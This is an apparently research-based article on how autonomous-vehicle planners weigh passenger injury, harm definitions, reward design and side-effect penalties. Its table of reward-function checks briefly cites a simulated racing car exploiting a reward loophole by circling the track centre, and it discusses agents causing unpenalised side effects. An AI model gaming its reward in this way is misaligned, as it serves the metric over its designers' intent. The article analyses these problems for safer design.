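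For standing passengers, the size of the acceleration seems to matter more than how suddenly it arrives, at least within the range that Krašna and colleagues tested, so a gentler onset may help less than planners assume. When the platform imitated a bus pulling away at 1.5 m/s², doubling the jerk made forward-facing volunteers take their first step sooner, after 0.41 seconds instead of 0.54, but hardly changed the share who fell into the harness (17% against 21%). Doubling the acceleration at the same jerk raised that share to 75%.

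### Out of position when the crash comes

If the manoeuvre fails to prevent a crash, it may still have changed the passengers' posture before impact. A head that has moved 20 cm forward is closer to the airbag and further from the headrest. *Integrated Evaluation of Pre-Crash Braking and Crash Injury Outcomes* explains that crash dummies reproduce this movement poorly because they lack a realistically jointed spine and muscles that tense. Researchers therefore measure how volunteers move under braking and use computer models of the human body to simulate the crash.

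Braking before a frontal crash also reduces the impact speed, and that benefit can easily outweigh the effect of the change in the occupant's posture. *Effects of Automated Emergency Braking and Seatbelt Pre-Pretensioning on Occupant Injury Risks* (2022) simulated a car heading for a full frontal collision at 80 km/h. Half a second of emergency braking cut the impact speed to 69 km/h. The predicted risk of concussion fell from 71% to 31%, even though the occupant was leaning forward when the crash began. Braking also lowered the predicted risk of at least two broken ribs, which was 100% without it.

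Tightening the seat belt as braking starts can keep people closer to their seats. In another simulation, from *Study of AEB and active seat belt on driver injury*, this cut the driver's head movement before the crash by 49% and chest movement by 67%. In the 2022 frontal simulations, the strongest tightening reduced the rib-fracture risk for a 45-year-old to about 48% but slightly raised the concussion risk, probably because the head met the airbag later, when the pressure was higher.

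In a collision from behind or from the side, another vehicle supplies most of the impact speed, so braking leaves the passenger out of position and may bring no benefit. Fei, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of out-of-Position Displacement during Emergency Braking on Occupant Whiplash Injury*, simulated rear-end collisions after braking at 0.8 g and 1.1 g. The forces linked to whiplash rose linearly with how far the occupant had moved forward. Tightening the belt did not fully solve the problem, since the neck still bent, and the forces exceeded the upper limits used in European safety ratings.

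When a van is close behind, hard braking makes a rear-end collision more likely and leaves the passenger more vulnerable if one happens.

*Occupant Kinematics During Pre-Crash Braking and Injury Analysis of Out-of-Position Occupants* (Cui, Cao and Yang, 2025) combined volunteer tests with simulation. In side impacts, occupants' displacement from braking raised peak sideways head acceleration by 79% and abdominal compression by 64%. The chest could also move beyond the area the side airbag covers. These are model results, and real injury rates may not rise in proportion.

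Reclined passengers are out of position before the car brakes. In US crash data cited in *Mitigate lumbar crash injury of reclined occupants with assisted repositioning device*, fully reclined occupants had a 77% higher fatality rate in frontal crashes than upright ones. Reclined occupants tend to slide under the lap belt, and more of the force runs along the spine. *The Effect of Changing the Angle of the Passenger Car Seat Backrest* (Frej, 2024) reports signs of a high whiplash risk in a dummy on a fully reclined seat, even at 20 km/h. If robotaxi companies offered reclining seats for comfort, more passengers would face these risks.

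One remedy is to move the seat before the car brakes. Since 2020, Hyundai's Genesis G80 has had a seat that shifts its occupant towards a normal position when a collision looks likely. Kang, Kim and colleagues, some of whom work for Hyundai, tested the idea on a sled with ten men in their twenties in *Occupant safety effectiveness of proactive safety seat in autonomous emergency braking* (2022). The seat had one second to move before braking began, enough to raise the backrest by 10°. Average peak head excursion fell from 210–270 mm to 55–127 mm, depending on the starting position.

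However, the seat has to start moving 2.6 seconds before the predicted collision, and the motor would need at least twice as long to bring a fully reclined passenger upright. A child who runs out between parked cars gives much less warning. The seat is more useful for dangers that develop slowly, such as traffic stopping ahead, where the planner could also brake earlier and more gently.

### Limits on how hard the planner may brake

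A planner can protect its passengers most directly through a constraint, such as a maximum deceleration. The right maximum depends on who is on board and whether they are holding on or wearing a belt. The table applies four limits to a shuttle. The first two are recommendations that Xu and colleagues report, the third comes from the seat friction assumed in the sliding example, and the last is an assumed value for hard braking with belts. The distances don't include how far the shuttle travels before it detects a danger and applies the brakes.

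| Passengers | Maximum deceleration | Stopping distance from 15 km/h | Highest speed that allows a stop within 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing free | 1.0 m/s² | 8.7 m | 9 km/h |
| Standing, holding a rail | 2.0 m/s² | 4.3 m | 12 km/h |
| Seated, no belt | 3.0 m/s² | 2.9 m | 15 km/h |
| Seated, belted | 8.0 m/s² | 1.1 m | 25 km/h |

A strict braking limit for standing passengers could make the shuttle hit a pedestrian it had room to avoid. Based on the last column, it seems better for the planner to keep the shuttle slow enough that it rarely needs to brake harder than the limit. After the Columbus incident, EasyMile and NHTSA agreed to ban standing passengers and fit seat belts. With those changes, a lower row of the table applies, and the shuttle can stop in a shorter distance without throwing anyone.

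Braking in two stages is another compromise. In the sequence that Kang and colleagues reproduced, the car brakes at 0.4 g from 1.6 seconds before the predicted collision, while steering away is still possible, and at 0.8 g from 0.6 seconds before it, when a collision looks unavoidable. The first stage gives the software time to cancel the braking if its prediction was wrong, before anyone feels the full force. But a car at 50 km/h that brakes at 0.4 g for one second and then at 0.8 g needs about 18 m to stop, compared with 12 m at 0.8 g throughout. It must therefore start braking 6 m earlier, when its prediction is less certain, and will probably brake needlessly more often.

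### Why a comfort penalty is not an injury model

The comfort terms in a planner's objective also discourage harsh manoeuvres. Squaring acceleration and jerk penalises one violent movement more than several mild ones, and gives the solver a smooth function. But these terms do not measure injury. Typaldos and colleagues note that the squared forward acceleration in their motorway planner also approximates fuel consumption well.

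In the shuttle example, the penalty is squared acceleration added up over time. For a stop at constant deceleration, this equals the deceleration multiplied by the initial speed, so it is 8 for the gentle stop and 16 for the hard one. The penalty only doubles, but the passenger goes from staying in her seat to sliding 0.7 m. The penalty would also be the same if she were wearing a belt or if the shuttle were empty.

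The penalty also grows with duration, so slowing at 1 m/s² for 25 seconds receives the same penalty as braking at 5 m/s² for one second, although only the harder braking is likely to throw anyone off a seat. A penalty on jerk has a similar weakness, since jerk made little difference to how many volunteers fell in the study by Krašna and colleagues.

Designers have a good reason to drop comfort in an emergency, as Geisslinger and colleagues do. The comfort term squares acceleration, so each second of braking at 1 g adds 24 times the penalty of a second at 2 m/s². A weight chosen to keep everyday driving smooth could therefore make the planner brake too gently to avoid a collision.

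But without another term for the passenger, the planner then ignores her even when it could protect her and still avoid the collision. Suppose the shuttle has 1.5 m to stop. Braking at 5 m/s² and braking at 3.4 m/s² both avoid the collision, but she slides 0.7 m at the higher rate and 0.2 m at the lower. A planner that scores only collision risk rates the two stops equally, and any uncertainty about the distance will push it towards the harder one. A separate term for sliding or falling that stays active during emergencies would let the planner weigh the harder stop's extra margin against the injury it might cause.

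## When does a manoeuvre count as harming someone?

An automated car carrying Bob along a motorway detects a stationary car ahead. Bob is supposed to get ten seconds' warning before he has to take over, but the collision is only eight seconds away. The software steers the car into the safety fence, and the impact injures Bob. If the car had done nothing, both he and the other driver would have suffered much worse injuries. Bob claims that the car harmed him.

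*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses this invented case to test a formal definition of harm. A planner needs such a definition if its designers think that injuring someone is worse than failing to protect them, as many people do when a car swerves away from one person and into another. A planner that only adds up expected injuries does not need one.

### Would Bob have been better off otherwise?

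The most widely accepted account in philosophy is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. By this test the car did not harm Bob, because going straight would have hurt him more.

The test fails in some well-known cases. Suppose an automated car knocks down a pedestrian a second before a lorry would have hit her just as hard. She would have been no better off without the first impact, so by this test the car did not harm her. Philosophers call this preemption. The test can also wrongly count a failure to help as harm. A stranger standing in the rain would be better off if a passing driver gave him a lift, but few people would say that a driver who does not stop harms him.

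Beckers and colleagues deal with preemption by using a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each. To find out what would have happened, one overrides a variable, leaves the other equations alone and recalculates. Bob's model works like this:

- If there is a stationary car ahead, the software steers into the fence.
- If the software steers, the car hits the fence.
- If there is a stationary car and the fence has not stopped Bob's car, the two cars collide.
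- Bob's outcome is worth 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car.

Their notion of causation is contrastive. The question is whether steering, rather than going straight, caused Bob to be injured rather than unhurt. The steering and the injury must both have happened, and the stated cause must contain nothing superfluous. Changing the action must change the outcome, but the analyst may hold other variables at the values they actually had. In the pedestrian's case, the lorry never hit her. If that is held fixed, she would have been unhurt had the car not hit her, so the car caused her injury.

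Bob's car did not hit the stationary car. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that the software had not steered into the fence, Bob would have been unhurt, so the steering caused his injury. In reality, the car could not have gone straight and missed the stationary car, but holding the fact fixed isolates the effect of the fence. A later condition accounts for the real alternative, which was hitting the stationary car.

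### The conditions for harm

Under the definition, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The person's outcome is worse than a default utility, a level of well-being that serves as the standard of comparison.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

For strict harm, the alternative must also not have led to something even worse.

If the default is that Bob arrives unhurt, his outcome of 0.5 is below the default of 1. Steering into the fence caused him to be injured rather than unhurt, so the car harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because going straight would have given him an outcome of 0. The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

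Bob replies that the car could have warned him, and that he would then have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. If he is right, the warning would have led to an outcome of 1, and the car strictly harmed him by steering into the fence instead. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle this dispute, but their definition shows that it is about which actions were available and how they would have turned out.

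The model leaves out braking, a more obvious option. At 110 km/h, a car eight seconds from an obstacle is about 245 m away, and braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in about 60 m. If the model includes braking, and nobody is following closely, the car strictly harmed Bob no matter how badly he drives. The manufacturer's defence works only because its software had just two actions to choose from. Any developer who used this defence would have to show that the planner's candidate actions included the reasonable alternatives.

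In a follow-up paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues measure harm by how far the actual outcome falls below the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. Bob's harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the default were 0.7, because people in a motorway emergency could expect no better, his harm would be 0.2. If the default were 0.5 or less, the car would not have harmed him.

### Harm compared with a default action

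Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default utility. Harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off if the agent had taken the default action in the same circumstances:

h = max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

where U is utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the person. Benefit is the same gap in the other direction. Before acting, the agent averages both over everything it does not know.

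Compared with going straight, the harm to Bob is zero and the benefit is 0.5. Richens and colleagues also define direct harm, which excludes indirect causal paths that the analyst selects. If the analyst ignores that hitting the fence spared Bob the other collision, the direct harm is 0.5. Richens and colleagues regard total and direct harm as answers to different questions. Intuitively, a thief who takes $1 from a man harms him, even if this prevents another thief from taking $2. Someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture arguably does not harm him, although the two cases have the same causal structure.

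Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. To make harm count for more, they subtract it again with a weight:

V = U − λh

The weight λ is called harm aversion. At zero, the agent maximises ordinary expected utility.

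In an invented example, a cyclist has fallen in front of an automated car, and a motorcyclist is riding in the next lane. In 100 such encounters, holding course would seriously injure the cyclist every time. Braking in lane would seriously injure the cyclist in 20 of them. Swerving would always miss the cyclist but would seriously injure the motorcyclist in 20. If utility is minus the number of serious injuries, braking and swerving both have an expected utility of −0.2 per encounter.

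Suppose the default is to hold course. Braking then benefits 80 cyclists and harms nobody, because the car would have hit the other 20 anyway. Swerving benefits all 100 cyclists but harms 20 motorcyclists who would otherwise have ridden past unhurt. The net benefit is 80 in both cases, but with λ = 1, braking scores −0.2 and swerving −0.4, so the planner brakes.

This preference can lead to more injuries. If the road is wet and braking injures 30 cyclists per 100 encounters instead of 20, the planner still brakes, because braking scores −0.3 and swerving scores −0.4. It accepts ten additional serious injuries per 100 encounters to avoid harming the motorcyclists, and would swerve only if λ were below 0.5. Reducing harm may sacrifice less in other settings. In a model of drug doses, Richens and colleagues found that a smaller dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the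 treatment's effect. It is unknown whether similar trade-offs are possible in emergency manoeuvres.

Harm aversion depends on what would otherwise have happened to the cyclist, not on whether the fall was the cyclist's fault, so it also differs from giving less weight to people who caused the danger.

### Choosing a default for a moving car

Richens and colleagues let whoever applies the definition choose the default, much as researchers choose what to give the control group in a drug trial. For a moving car, the obvious candidates are to hold course, brake in lane, or do what a careful human would do. The table gives the harm from each manoeuvre in the cyclist example, in serious injuries per 100 encounters. It assumes the careful human would have slowed early and stopped in time.

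| Default | Harm from holding course | Harm from braking | Harm from swerving | Best choice at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 0 | 0 | 20 | Brake |
| Brake in lane | 80 | 0 | 20 | Brake |
| Careful human | 100 | 20 | 20 | Brake or swerve |

If the default is to hold course, driving into the cyclist counts as harming nobody. Beckers and colleagues raise the same objection in medicine, where a default of no treatment means that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. The objective still counts the cyclist's injuries in U, so this rarely changes which manoeuvre the planner chooses. But if ice makes braking useless and λ is above 4, the planner will hit the cyclist in all 100 encounters rather than swerve and hit the motorcyclist in 20. If the default is instead what the careful human would do, the planner swerves whatever the value of λ.

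Braking in lane is a simple default to specify, but it can't be used to measure harm from the same braking, because no action is harmful compared with itself. If the default for the Zoox car in Las Vegas is to brake just as hard as it did, the measured harm to the motorcyclist who ran into it is zero. Beckers and colleagues raise the same problem with the example of a patient who has a rare allergic reaction to a standard drug. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and doesn't imply approval, and that one can compare the drug with no drug instead. For a needless stop, the natural comparison is with holding course. Engineers therefore need different defaults to measure the harm done by braking and by swerving.

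The careful human default is closest to the standard in the draft global regulation. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar default in medicine, the clinical guideline. Under that default, a doctor who withholds treatment that the guideline recommends can harm a patient by doing nothing.

With this default, whether braking counts as harm depends on when the imagined human takes over. In the table, the human has been driving for a while and has already slowed down. A human who took over only at the last moment would need time to react and might hit the cyclist in 35 encounters. Braking would then harm nobody, assuming the car stops in time whenever the human would have. Using the later takeover tests only the final manoeuvre, while using the earlier one also shows whether the planner had been driving too fast.

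Beckers and colleagues compare all the options at once, so they don't have to choose a default action. If the default utility is that of being unhurt, their definition gives the same numbers as the bottom row, since swerving would have spared the 20 cyclists the car hits when it brakes. Richens and colleagues object that this definition judges each action against the best one in hindsight. The planner cannot know in advance which 20 encounters will end badly if it brakes.

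### Is the concept of harm worth keeping?

The philosopher Ben Bradley argued in 2012 that no existing definition of harm survived the counterexamples. He wrote, as *A Simple Analysis of Harm* quotes him, that the concept deserves to "go the way of phlogiston". He called it a "Frankensteinian jumble" that philosophers should replace with "more well-behaved notions".

Beckers and colleagues reply that many of the counterexamples are familiar puzzles about causation, which causal models already solve. Their definition handles failures to benefit with an explicit default. The stranger in the rain had no claim to a lift, so his default is to stay wet, and a driver who passes him does not harm him. Beckers and colleagues accept that people may disagree about the default, but they see this as an advantage because the definition makes clear what the disagreement is about.

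This answer suits a court or an accident inquiry, where people can argue about the default. It helps a planner less, because someone has to set the default before the car drives, and Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing it. Their definition may also count too many cases as harm. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier, but if the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed him. The soldier was certain to die, yet if we hold fixed that the other sharpshooter did not shoot, we can conclude that the officer harmed him. The condition for strict harm does not rule this out, because the alternative was equally bad, not worse.

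A more practical objection is that a planner can minimise total injury without any concept of harm. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, defend a version of this view for medicine, in which doctors choose the treatment with the highest expected utility. They show that counting the patients whom a treatment leaves worse off can produce circular rankings of treatments. In their hypothetical tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics are at least as likely to help as to harm compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics are at least as likely to help as to harm compared with strong ones. But the weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would.

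The circle appears because the method counts every worsening equally and changes the baseline from one comparison to the next. Richens and colleagues propose an objective that weighs harm by its size and uses one default, so each trajectory gets a single score and the scores cannot form a circle. A planner that compared each new plan with its previous one, and counted only how often someone ended up worse off, could still produce a circle.

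Sawant and Stensrud's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that harm depends on two outcomes for the same person, and nobody can observe both. Suppose braking and swerving each hurt the passenger in 20 of 100 encounters. If they are the same 20 encounters, swerving does no harm compared with braking. If they are different encounters, swerving harms 20 passengers. Expected utility is the same in both cases, and crash records cannot show which is true, because the car drives through each encounter only once.

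Richens and colleagues defend harm aversion by proving that, under mild assumptions, any objective based only on actions and outcomes can become needlessly harmful when conditions change. For example, a fixed penalty for hitting anyone in the next lane would work in the cyclist example, but it would also penalise the car for hitting a motorcyclist who was already sliding into its path. An action is "needlessly harmful" here if it does more harm than another action with at least the same expected utility. Someone who cares only about minimising the total number of injuries loses nothing by choosing the more harmful of two equally good actions, so the proof will persuade only people who already think that it matters how an injury comes about.

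Minimising expected harm can also conflict with what passengers want. In another invented example from Beckers and colleagues, driving at 80% of the speed limit cuts the risk of a fatal crash from one in a million trips to one in two million, but most people prefer a driverless car that drives at the limit. The definition can reproduce this preference if it treats such small probabilities as zero. Ignoring small risks may describe how individuals think, but it would be a poor rule for a manufacturer, because over 100 million trips the faster policy would lead to about 50 more fatal crashes.

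### Harm as a constraint in vehicle control

The closest thing to a harm-averse planner so far exists only in simulation. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) trained vehicle controllers by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, using a version of Richens and colleagues' definition of harm as a constraint. Ordinary methods penalise every breach of a safety limit and raise the penalty until the breaches stop. If the vehicle sometimes starts where a breach is unavoidable, the penalty keeps rising and training becomes unstable.

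Vaskov and colleagues penalise the controller only for doing worse than a default policy, such as braking, would have done from the same position. The simulator replays the situation under the default policy with the same road friction and other conditions, providing a comparison that crash records cannot. They chose a default policy over a default utility because the utility would require a separate analysis of what the vehicle could achieve in each state. In tests with a rover on a track with uncertain grip and a tractor-trailer parking, their method produced safer controllers than existing constrained methods.

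On a real road, the software would have to estimate the friction. The constraint's strictness also depends on its default. If braking, the default, would have led to a crash, the controller is not penalised for causing an equally bad one.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that estimates the harm for each recorded data point, subtracts a penalty from the recorded outcome and trains on the adjusted data. In simulations it reduced harm while keeping outcomes relatively good. A developer could in principle apply it to driving logs, but would first have to estimate what would have happened if the car had acted differently.

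## How can a planner be made to avoid side effects that its objective leaves out?

A harm-averse planner can protect a motorcyclist only if its designers thought to include motorcyclists in its utility function. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that earns a reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands on the quickest route, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such effect in advance. Without a penalty, the robot may do such damage for even a tiny gain in speed.

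Driving objectives are especially prone to such gaps because driving affects so many people. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) lists progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, passenger experience and effects outside the vehicle as things an objective might have to measure. An objective can leave something out even after careful safety work. In an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a car that reliably yields to pedestrians still soaks them by driving fast through puddles, because that is the fastest way to travel.

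### An objective with no term for the vehicle behind

Wu, Huang and Lv (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car to steer directly from camera images. Their objective has three weighted terms:

J = w₁C_collision + w₂C_jerk + w₃C_lane

The collision term covers the obstacle ahead and the nearest obstacle or road edge to the side. The jerk term penalises abrupt changes in how fast the car turns, and the lane term penalises distance from the desired position across the road.

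None of these terms changes if a van is three metres behind. This did little harm in the experiment, because the learned software only steered, a separate controller held the speed, and the other cars in training were stationary. But if a designer used the same objective to control the brakes, a full stop would reduce the risk ahead, and the objective would not penalize its effect on the van. It would not penalize the effect on the passenger either, since the jerk term measures only turning.

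Adding a term for the van to the objective would not be enough. The software's only input is a forward-facing 64 × 64 pixel image, so it would be penalized for collisions it could not anticipate. It would also need a rear sensor and training with traffic behind it. Wu and colleagues were testing a faster training method, for which a simple objective was reasonable.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred to make collision avoidance a hard constraint, but they found this impractical in a learning method that improves by small steps, so they gave collisions a much larger weight than the other terms in the objective. Designers can easily underestimate how large such a weight needs to be.

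### What published rewards accept

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail. They describe eight checks for reward functions, which also apply to planners' cost functions because a reward is a cost with the sign reversed. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a flaw, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Finding or example |
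|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a habit, such as keeping to the lane centre, without a guarantee that this is safe for learning? | 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits; none of the eight examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 tolerated more than a drunk teenage driver's crash rate |
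| Can the learner exploit a loophole? | A simulated racing car kept returning to the track centre, at the expense of its racing line |
| Is an outcome missing? | Example: no term for passenger experience |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | Example: separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 cases where they described the process |
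| Is the published description incomplete? | Yes, in 9 of 10 papers |

The second check was to compare a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Most of the reward functions gave so many points for progress that the crash scored higher. The motorway planner whose objective penalised driving slowly more than hitting the car in front had a similar flaw.

The third check finds the crash rate at which a reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

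p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

where G is a trip's total reward and p is the share of trips that succeed. Suppose a successful 1 km trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash halfway earns −90. The two sides are equal when p is 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. The car covers 9 km on the successful trips and half a kilometre on the other, so this reward accepts one collision every 9.5 km. To demand 100,000 km between collisions, the designer would have to set the crash at about −1,000,000.

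Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would still count as acceptable. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, but the gap is so large that neither affects the conclusion much. These were research systems from 2021 or earlier, so the result does not describe today's robotaxis.

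One reason to keep the crash penalty low is that an agent crashes constantly early in training, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

Designers could run the same calculation for secondary harm. If a reward gives 10 points per kilometre and deducts 50 when a passenger falls, a planner would score higher by driving than by staying parked, even if someone fell every 6 km.

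### Penalising change in general

Amodei and colleagues also suggested penalising any large change to the surroundings, so that designers would not have to think of every vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a penalty from the task reward at every step:

total reward = r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between the two states, and β sets the weight of that difference.

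Their measure, relative reachability, is based on what the agent can still bring about:

d(s, s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The reachability R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from state s to state x and 0 if it never can. In some versions it also falls with the number of steps needed. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable. Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of possible goals. It averages how much the agent's ability to achieve each goal has changed, and in its usual form it counts gains as well as losses.

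The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to break. A stepwise baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action, avoided both problems. It worked well in all three main test worlds when combined with either relative reachability or attainable utility.

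In a moving car, however, doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a winding road, where a car that stops steering will crash. Since the crash would spill a passenger's coffee anyway, the planner receives no penalty for spilling it.

The same flaw could hide serious injuries, just as a default of going straight put the harm to Bob at zero. If the car brakes hard for a stopped lorry and throws a passenger against a seat, relative reachability may register no loss, because the baseline is a crash. Attainable utility instead penalises avoiding the lorry, because doing so preserves many abilities that the crash would have destroyed, and the measure counts gains as change.

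Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) wrote in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that designing a safe baseline for continuous control was an open problem, and that researchers had to solve it before using impact penalties in such tasks. Following the road or braking in lane would be a better baseline than doing nothing, but someone has to choose it, just as someone has to choose the default in a definition of harm.

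Traffic is also difficult because even ordinary braking changes the positions of the cars behind. Lindner and colleagues point out that in surroundings this sensitive, a strong penalty on side effects discourages the agent from acting at all, while a weak one fails to prevent real side effects.

Relative reachability also quickly becomes impractical to calculate exactly, because it compares every pair of states. A car on a 15 × 15 grid has 225 positions and about 50,000 ordered pairs, but adding one other vehicle raises the number of pairs to about 2.6 billion.

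Both measures concern what the agent itself can still do, but a rear-end collision may leave the van driver unable to work even if the robotaxi can carry on. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue that a penalty should explicitly include effects on others, which is closer to what a planner needs. They too tested their method in gridworlds.

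### Giving up some task performance

Another approach is to rank the objectives. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) puts the task first and side effects second, but allows the agent to fall short of its best task performance by up to a fixed amount, called slack. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates slack with the instruction to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible time.

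Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, calculate how much slack is necessary to avoid known side effects altogether:

1. Find the best plan for the task and record its expected cost.
2. Remove every action that causes a side effect, and solve the problem again.
3. If a plan still exists, the slack is the difference between the two costs. If none exists, no amount of slack is enough.

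Suppose a route has 20 squares, three of them with puddles, and the planner's objective assigns a penalty of 1 to each square driven fast and 2 to each square driven slowly. The fastest trip has a total penalty of 20. Slowing for every puddle raises the total to 23, which requires a slack of 3. If the owner allowed a slack of only 2, the car would slow for two puddles, and would choose those with pedestrians nearby.

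The driving test by Saisubramanian and colleagues used these speed costs on five layouts of a 15 × 15 grid. Driving through a puddle at speed carried a penalty of 5, or 10 if the splash happened near a pedestrian. The car started with no information about these penalties and learned them from feedback. With some kinds of feedback, 500 examples were enough to reduce the penalties significantly. Across this test and another in which a robot pushed a box, the slack needed was typically within 15% of the task's cost. As the slack increased from 40% to 100% of the calculated amount, penalties tended to fall, while the task's cost changed little.

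The mathematical guarantee is stricter than the total suggests. To ensure that the whole trip stays within a slack of δ, the method permits an action only if it is worse than the best one by at most

η = (1 − γ)δ

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count for less. With the test's γ of 0.95 and a slack of 3, η is 0.15. Slowing for one puddle costs 1 extra, so a strict application of the rule would forbid it. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* cites an argument that ignoring this limit can still work in practice, at the price of the guarantee.

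A small change in slack can also switch the planner to a different manoeuvre. In the earlier example of a car pulling out of a driveway, the risks of hitting it were 1 for swerving, 2 for braking hard and 12 for braking gently. The combined risks to the passenger and from the van were 24, 33 and 5, in the same order. Suppose the planner gives the car pulling out top priority. With a slack of 10, gentle braking is just outside the limit, so the planner swerves, for a total risk of 25. With a slack of 11, it brakes gently, for a total risk of 17.

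Saisubramanian and colleagues intend the method for side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and they acknowledge that dangerous ones would have to rank above the task. Because the method ranks the task first, a planner with 15% slack would not accept a 16% delay, even to prevent an injury.

### Learning the missing penalty from people

Of the several kinds of feedback used in the puddle test, exact penalties for randomly chosen situations were the most informative, but people can rarely supply exact numbers. Approving or rejecting actions is easier. However, a strict judge treats a splash on an empty pavement and a soaked pedestrian as equally bad, and a lenient one never teaches the car about mild effects.

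Corrections needed the fewest examples, but someone had to watch constantly, and the software wrongly treated every action other than the corrected one as unacceptable. Demonstrations needed less supervision but taught nothing about situations the demonstrator never entered. The car could also learn by trying actions and receiving the penalties, which Saisubramanian and colleagues recommend doing in a simulator.

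Feedback helps only if the software can detect what caused the harm. When the researchers removed puddles and pedestrians from the car's description of its surroundings, leaving only its speed, the software learned less well, because it could not detect why driving fast was penalized only some of the time. The same problem would arise if a passenger pressed a button after every harsh stop but the software did not record whether she was wearing a seat belt.

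The method also assumes that a side effect immediately follows a single action. In a rear-end collision, however, a van may hit the car a second or two after the car starts braking, because of the whole sequence of speeds. The software would have to determine which part of that sequence to penalise.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that a method using both explicit and implicit feedback reduced side effects in four simulated settings, including some where the agent could not avoid them completely.

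### Changing the road or the cabin

Changing the surroundings is sometimes easier than changing the planner. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a method called environment shaping. The agent shows a person some sample trips, and the person looks for side effects and chooses the change to the surroundings whose benefit most exceeds its cost. The agent then plans again, and they repeat this until the side effects are tolerable or no change is worthwhile. The person undoes any change that would prevent the agent from completing its task within the slack.

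The 2022 paper tests this on a 25 × 15 grid with potholes. Driving fast through a shallow pothole gives the passenger a bumpy ride and has a penalty of 2. Driving fast through a deep one may also damage the car and has a penalty of 5. Filling a pothole costs 2. If the car would otherwise hit it once at speed, filling a deep one therefore saves 3 overall, and filling a shallow one saves nothing. Lowering the speed limit costs 0.5 per pothole but makes the trip slower.

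The researchers allowed the car 25% slack. When the designer could consider every modification, ten sample trips were enough to eliminate the side effects. Considering only four modifications reduced the side effects but did not eliminate them. Feedback alone failed because the car's software recorded only the car's position and had no information about potholes.

After the Columbus incident, EasyMile and NHTSA agreed on seat belts and warning signs, which apply the same logic to the cabin. Roads are harder to change because other people use them. A lower speed limit, for example, slows every driver, and the method does not account for effects on others.

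### From grids to driving simulators

The puddle and pothole grids contain no other vehicles. More realistic tests have used ordered objectives in driving simulators, usually with safety as one of the named objectives. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) deducts one point for a collision, keeps every action that is good enough on that objective, and then uses the next objective to choose among them. This avoids weights, but the thresholds for "good enough" also need manual tuning, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

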